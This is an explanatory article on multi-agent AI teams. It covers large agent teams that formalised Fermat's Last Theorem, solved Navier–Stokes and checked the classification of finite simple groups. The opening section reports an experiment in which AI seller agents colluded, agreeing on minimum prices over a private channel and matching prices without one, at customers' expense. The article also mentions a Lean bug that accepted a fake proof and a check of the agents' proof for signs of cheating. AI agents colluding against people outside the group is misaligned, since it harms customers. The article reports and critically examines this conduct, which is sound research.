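Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit:

profit = (price − wholesale price) × units sold

Suppose the wholesale price is $10 and 100 customers would each pay up to $20. If three sellers all charge $16, they share the customers and make about $200 each. A seller who cuts the price to $15 attracts everyone and makes $500, so the others have to cut their prices too, and competition pushes the price down towards $10. If all three stick to $16, the customers pay $600 more in total than at $10, and the sellers keep that as profit.

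When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report how far above the wholesale price they settled. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, so the matching is much weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimums. People also fix prices, and there were no human sellers for comparison.

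The same kind of agents all defected at once in the prisoner's dilemma, so copies don't cooperate in every game. When they do, the outcome can look better by the usual measures than it is. The sellers reached an agreement and raised their joint profit, but the customers who paid for it weren't part of the negotiation. Anthropic suggested a shared forum to stop agents from flooding a system with requests, but sellers could use such a forum to set prices. Training agents to work together could also lead them to collude unless they learn when they are supposed to compete.

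## Large agent teams that finished hard mathematical projects

Mathematics has produced the strongest practical evidence for large agent teams. Agents trying to prove the same theorem have little reason to cheat each other. In August 2026, dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic reported in November that a team of 1,000 had repeated the work. About 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents had helped it check the longest proof people have ever written.

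### Turning a proof into code

All of these projects except the Navier–Stokes one were formalisations. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A proof written for people skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean allows no gaps. Such a proof also relies on results from many other papers. Lean's main library, Mathlib, covers only a small part of known mathematics, so anyone formalising a modern proof has to formalise much of the background too.

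Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is prime, because no such number exists. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched the intended mathematics.

### The first Fermat team

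Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic says that when its researcher Tianyi Peng set teams of Claude agents to formalise it, they had some early success but then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory where Peng and others built Prove2Me, adds that agents duplicated each other's work.

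The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. Chen and colleagues explain why having many agents fill gaps in a shared set of files works badly. A change to one file can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other.

Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof and keeps a graph of which statements depend on which. Suppose one agent proves that theorem T follows from lemmas A, B and C, and Lean checks that proof. Other agents can then work on the lemmas without reading the proof of T, and can split each lemma further. Once they have proved all three, the platform marks T as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a finished proof can't break because someone changed a statement it depends on.

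This also removes much of the waiting that normally slows a team down. An agent can use A to prove T before anyone has proved A, as long as the agents agree on how A is stated.

That agreement can fail if two agents write the same lemma in incompatible forms, so that neither can use the other's proof, or if a lemma is false, which invalidates every proof that relies on it. In an earlier project on Prove2Me, one agent relied on a lemma that left out a boundary case, and another agent disproved it. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

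Prove2Me normally asks a person to approve the main statements before work starts. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, and the agents wrote and checked the rest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how they corrected each other:

- Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early.
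- On the third day, an agent gave up its planned route after a colleague pointed out a mistake.
- On the fourth, an agent noticed that a lemma that a colleague expected to take days depended on a result that the project expected to take months.

Claude chose most of these excerpts, so they don't show how often the agents missed such mistakes. The team's forecasts were also sometimes far too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but the agents finished it that evening.

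The agents completed the proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib has, and proved about 29,500 theorems that the final proof uses. Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise.

The successful team used Prove2Me and also inherited work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. Besides keeping track of the project, Prove2Me made compiling faster and let agents search for results they could reuse. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further than Anthropic's account by treating Prove2Me as the only thing that changed between failure and success.

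### A thousand agents repeat the proof

For the second run, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance. Martin describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, all using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the runs with 100 agents. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database, and merged their proofs through Git, a standard tool for managing code.

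The prompt told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but gave no other advice on how to organise. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left.

The team had a large head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. A complete formal proof also existed by then, so the route was known to work.

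| | First team | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Output tokens per hour, whole team | about 23 million | about 70 million |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about one-seventh as long |

The team of 1,000 was about nine times as fast. To see where the gain came from, it helps to write the time as

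time = output tokens needed ÷ output tokens the team writes per hour

The larger team needed a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, so each difference sped up the project by a factor of about three. Having more agents can directly explain the faster writing. The lower token count is probably due more to the newer model and the head start, though the agents may also have duplicated less work.

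Anthropic says only that the first team had dozens of agents. If it had 50, the team of 1,000 was 20 times as large but produced about three times as many tokens per hour. Many of the 1,000 agents may have been waiting for an assignment or for Lean to check their work.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents had no finished proof to follow, so their project is a better test of discovery than the formalisations.

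According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents to work on several famous problems on 1 September. Agents could send messages within their own group, and different groups got different versions of a problem. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

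Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them among the groups. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI's Dan Roberts compares this to a bumblebee carrying pollen. Lattimer and colleagues' mathematics prover also had agents explore separately before working together.

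A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI adopted a method he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been using, but OpenAI denies seeing their work.

Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. No agent could have read more than a small fraction of those messages. The project succeeded without anything like the complete communication that Patel expects inside AI firms.

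It was also expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

During the run, OpenAI switched to a version of its model that had been trained further, added agents, and changed their instructions. It doesn't report a smaller team working on the same problem, so it's unclear whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

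### The longest proof

Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and the classification theorem lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

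People had a larger part in this project than in the Fermat ones. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and show the initial plan they gave the agents, which had 108 milestones. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the project also had about 380 smaller tasks. The project is therefore evidence about a mixed organisation of people and agents, and it is hard to say how much of the coordination the agents did themselves.

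The work found 34 notable problems in the published record, along with many misprints and other minor errors. The most serious was a 1986 argument that relied on a false claim. According to Huxiu, Axiom's system closed the gap with a new theorem, developed with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The false claim had stood for 40 years in a literature where mathematicians routinely build on each other's results, much as agents build on a wrong number in shared notes.

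### Why these jobs suited large teams

In all these projects, many agents could do useful work at once. The formalisations split into thousands of statements, and the Navier–Stokes groups could try different approaches. The agents also had shared records of what others had done, such as Prove2Me's graph or the database. The Navier–Stokes groups had their messages and the summaries Codex made.

The formalisation teams also had a very reliable checker in Lean, which rejects a faulty proof before anyone can build on it. The checkers in *TeamBench*, by comparison, approved about half of the bad work they saw. Without a reliable checker, even a tiny error rate would have ruined the Fermat proof. If agents got each of its 29,500 theorems right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of getting them all right would be about 5%.

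Lean can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a tiny fake proof of the theorem. Anthropic therefore ran its proof through two independent checkers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, also inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs and found no sign of cheating.

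OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof first, and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours formalising it in Lean and checking it. During the search, the agents had to judge ideas by reasoning about them or running code. This is harder than having Lean check them, but mathematics still ranks high on demonstrability.

The number of agents is a poor guide to how much a team can produce. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 30,000 agents using Claude Opus 4.5 formalised a combinatorics textbook in a week, writing 130,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook in 13 days, on subscriptions costing $400. The books, models and pricing all differed, so the comparison can't show how much Prove2Me itself saved.

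### Agents and human formalisers

Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem and has led the community effort since 2024. Agents finished in 11 days, so they can almost certainly now formalise known mathematics much faster than people, but we can infer little from this about whether they coordinate better.

Much of the difference comes from individual ability. Few people know both the number theory and Lean well enough to do this work, while every copy of Claude has some command of both. Agents can also work all night, and Anthropic could add more of them.

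The costs are hard to compare too. The Next Web estimates that 6 billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.1. The estimate leaves out the tokens the agents read and the researchers' time. Anthropic's own costs may also be lower than the public price. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his grant.

The two projects also have different goals. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) describes formalizing a modern proof in Lean, whereas the agents followed an account from 1995. His grant commits him to adding foundational number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide to help people explore the proof. Anthropic's code isn't in a form suitable for Mathlib, and it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the library does. Mathlib already has around 3,000 open proposals for changes, so people would struggle to review millions more lines.

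In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think a badly done effort would waste resources at best, and more likely do lasting damage.

The agents also benefited from human work. They adapted 106 files from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's, and the opening of their proof follows his project's plan. The classification theorem has no human formalisation to compare with. In a Lean community discussion (2024), one member thought the proof was too long for people to formalise and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

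### What a fair test would need

Chen and colleagues say researchers would have to keep the same model and change only the harness to separate their effects. A test of teamwork would also have to give every arrangement the same statements, starting library, human help and total tokens, preferably on several theorems that nobody has formalised yet.

A useful comparison for the team would be 1,000 agents that each get some of the statements in advance but can't exchange messages or see each other's notes. If the communicating team proved more statements with the same number of tokens, communication would explain the difference. Comparing the team with 1,000 agents that each try to prove the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem would be less useful. If those agents split 2 billion output tokens, each would have only 2 million and would almost certainly fail.

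A single agent with good notes would be another useful comparison, but at 100 tokens a second it would need about 230 days to write 2 billion tokens. Researchers could use a smaller theorem, or count how many statements each side had proved when its tokens ran out. They could also repeat the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

To compare how well agents and people coordinate, researchers would first have to measure how quickly each member proves similar statements alone. Suppose ten people can each prove 5 statements a week alone, but together they prove only 40 a week, losing 20% of their potential output. If 1,000 agents can each prove 5 an hour alone but only 1,500 an hour together, they lose 70%. The agents would still finish the same project far sooner, even though the people coordinated better.
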